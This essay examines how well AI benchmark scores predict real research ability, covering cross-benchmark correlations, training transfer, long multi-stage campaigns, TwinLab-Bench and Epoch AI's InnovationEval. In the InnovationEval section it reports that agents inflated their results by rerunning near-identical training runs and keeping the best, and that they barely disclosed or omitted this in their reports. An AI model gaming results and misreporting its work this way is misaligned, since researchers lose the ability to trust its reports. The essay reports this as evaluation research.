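If benchmark scores predict how well models do research, they should at least predict scores on other benchmarks. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, models with a high average on real data also tended to have a high average in the simulator. The correlation across the fourteen models is 0.83, and it is the same without GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest, so the pattern isn't due to that one model.

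The correlation between GPT-6's two scores on the same problem is much weaker, at 0.06, partly because each score comes from a single run and is therefore affected by chance. If half the variation in each score were noise, the underlying correlation would still be only about 0.12. The scoring method also weakens the correlation, because a model can score high for fit on a problem with a poor published formula even if the underlying law is hard to find.

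A laboratory can therefore use the averages to choose a model, but they are weak evidence of whether that model will solve the laboratory's particular problem. Both settings also use the same scientific topics and named variables, and a research project may differ from either setting much more than the two differ from each other.

Model rankings can change from one field to another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra's score of 170 in mathematics is a record, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164.

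The best model on a benchmark may also fall short of what an employer needs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for its employees.

### What carries over from training

If a benchmark exercises general research skills, training on some of its worlds should help with others. Lorup tested this with a small model of nine billion parameters. The model played puzzles from Openhagen Worlds, and Lorup trained it on its successful runs and some successful runs by larger models.

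The model's success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8% on fresh puzzles from the twelve main families used in training, and from 8.3% to 16.7% on three families left out of training. In one trained family, finding a contaminated sample, the model improved mostly because it learned to submit valid actions. Its success rate on the other eleven rose by only 3.4 percentage points. All the improvement on the untrained families came from two of the three, so it is weak evidence of a general gain.

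The success rate also did not reflect a change in the model's method. Some puzzles ask for the joint effect of two causes, which an agent should find by intervening. Before training, the model answered 5 of 23 such questions from the initial observations alone. After training, it did so for 19 of 24, yet its success rate on the whole family of puzzles barely changed, from 11% to 14%. Lorup recommends keeping a successful run for training only if the agent performed the relevant experiment.

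Reinforcement learning produced a much larger gain, but only on the kind of task the model practised. Lorup used two kinds of simulated laboratory. In a replication world, the agent reads a claim about a treatment, analyses the original data, and plans and runs a new experiment to check the claim. In a method-comparison world, it decides whether a new way of measuring patient samples can replace an established one.

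| Training | Success in new replication worlds | Success in new method-comparison worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.1% | 14.1% |
| Replication worlds only | 72.1% | 12.5% |
| Both kinds of world | 58.3% | 32.8% |

Both kinds of world require the agent to choose a sample size and analyse noisy measurements, yet practice in replication did not help with method comparison. With only eight method-comparison worlds in the test and one training run for each mixture, the experiment could have missed a small transfer effect. Still, a reader who saw only the 72.1% might take the model for a capable laboratory assistant, so it helps to know whether an agent trained on tasks of the same kind before relying on its score.

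### Longer investigations

Research projects also last longer than most benchmark runs, and later steps depend on earlier conclusions. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting all eight steps right in an eight-step project. Openhagen Worlds includes campaigns in which the agent must commit to several answers about the same hidden system. In the eight-stage campaigns that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished, it got the first answer right more than 80% of the time and the eighth 38% of the time.

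GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, solved 12 of 14 three-stage campaigns and all 14 five-stage ones, but only 8 of 14 with eight or more stages. In a trial version with 20 batches of coins, it solved one of eight campaigns, while Lorup's scripted solver solved all eight. It had little trouble with single questions that had extra hidden structure. According to the logs of failed runs, it often lost measurements that it had not written down or had written down without the numbers.

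These campaigns deliberately limit the agent's memory to recent records and a small notebook, whereas a laboratory could let it search a complete log. The results are therefore better evidence about how agents plan and take notes under tight limits than about how long a project they could handle with good records.

### Experiments in copies of real laboratories

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) gives agents problems that real laboratories faced. Each of the 52 tasks has its own laboratory, and most are each drawn from a single laboratory's records, such as an open notebook or a paper with its raw data. The agent receives what the laboratory knew by a chosen date, designs experiments in ordinary language and writes a report. A judge then compares the report with what the laboratory found after that date.

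A second agent simulates the laboratory. It returns the recorded result if the record includes the requested experiment, and otherwise runs a program that the designers fitted to the laboratory's data. When Wan and Zhu replayed requests that real laboratories had made, a language model with only the task description deviated from the record 41% of the time, compared with 2% for the agent with the records and programs. They also hid some known measurements and rebuilt the programs without them. The rebuilt programs' typical error was 0.74% for settings between known ones and 2.47% for settings outside the known range.

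This makes TwinLab-Bench closer to laboratory work than a world with an invented force. The agent doesn't choose from a fixed list of experiments, and a strange reading may come from a faulty instrument instead of a new law. But the agent doesn't handle any equipment, and the designers had to choose problems with a documented answer. An unresolved dispute would be hard to include, although in some tasks the right answer is that the budget is too small to settle the question.

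Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 40.2. A run gets zero unless it earns full marks on every essential point, so an average of 45 doesn't mean the typical report was 45% right. Successful routes from the records scored 97.8 on average when Wan and Zhu replayed them. This shows the tasks have solutions, but not that a scientist would score 97.8 without hindsight.

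Memory seems to explain little of the results. Without tools, Opus 5.5 recalled none of the published conclusions, and it passed no task when it had no budget for experiments. Wan and Zhu also changed the hidden truth in some tasks but kept the agent's starting documents the same. In eight of the ten cases that could be judged, the agent's conclusion followed the new truth.

The failures resemble the habits that Ríos-García and colleagues found in older models. Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 valid runs on tasks that needed experiments, and in seven of those runs the main error was accepting a mechanism without testing it. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. The agent checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the sample.

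A written exam on experimental design would not predict these results well. Opus 5.5 wrote a plan before each run. It earned 87% of the marks on key decisions the plan stated in full, but still earned 62% on those the plan did not mention. When it lost marks on a decision it had planned correctly, it had usually carried out the plan and then misread the results or reported them badly.

### Inventing a training method

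*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test built on a current problem in AI research. The agent has to invent a way to improve a language model after its main training. To judge success, InnovationEval compares the agent's method with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

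Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and for the same training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. This is a demanding comparison, because Owen and Bye chose a human project that had worked. A fairer test of whether agents match researchers would also include the many human projects that fail.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the best of them. If a method has no effect and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described the reruns in its log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol did not mention its reruns in its report.

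DiscoverPhysics largely avoids this problem for predictions, because the scorer runs the submitted law on new test cases. A research team, however, often has to start from the agent's own report. An agent can therefore do well on benchmarks and still produce work that takes researchers a lot of time to check.

Epoch AI later ran two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a method based on part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the published result, which shows that access to the idea was not enough to make it work. Because of that probable exposure to the paper, these runs can't show whether the models could have invented the method.

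A model couldn't have memorized the answer to a question taken from an unpublished paper. Researchers call a test that uses such questions a shadow evaluation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about these tests, describes agents' lack of creativity and judgment as a current limitation. It adds that even if agents overcome this, the need for data from real-world experiments could slow progress.

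### Low scores and proved theorems

A low score can also lead readers to underestimate AI's ability to make important discoveries. The best agent averaged 45 on TwinLab-Bench, but AI systems proved major open theorems in the autumn of 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

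Lean is a programming language for proofs. A program checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, without needing an answer key. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem holds in every case it covers. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and that nobody has added an unjustified assumption.

Experiments can't provide that kind of certainty, because they cover only some cases. Checking cases by exact calculation has the same limitation. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so someone who tested those forty cases might think that it always does. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Nobody could prove the false claim, because a proof would have to cover every n. Scientific measurements are also noisy, and two laws may agree within the noise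 everywhere the instruments can measure, as the six formulas for the proton did.

The difference affects how useful repeated attempts are. If an agent finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker can identify. But if the agent proposes 500 laws for a noisy dataset, some wrong ones may fit better than the right one by chance. More attempts can make it harder to choose the right law unless the agent also runs experiments to distinguish between them.

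The same model could therefore be excellent at finding proofs and unreliable in a laboratory. Some laboratory problems are closer to mathematics because each proposed answer can be checked. For example, a chemist looking for a molecule that binds to a particular protein can measure whether each candidate binds, so an agent that is usually wrong may still be useful. Explaining why the molecule binds is harder to check, because the chemist has to rule out other explanations and no single measurement does that for every explanation an agent might propose.
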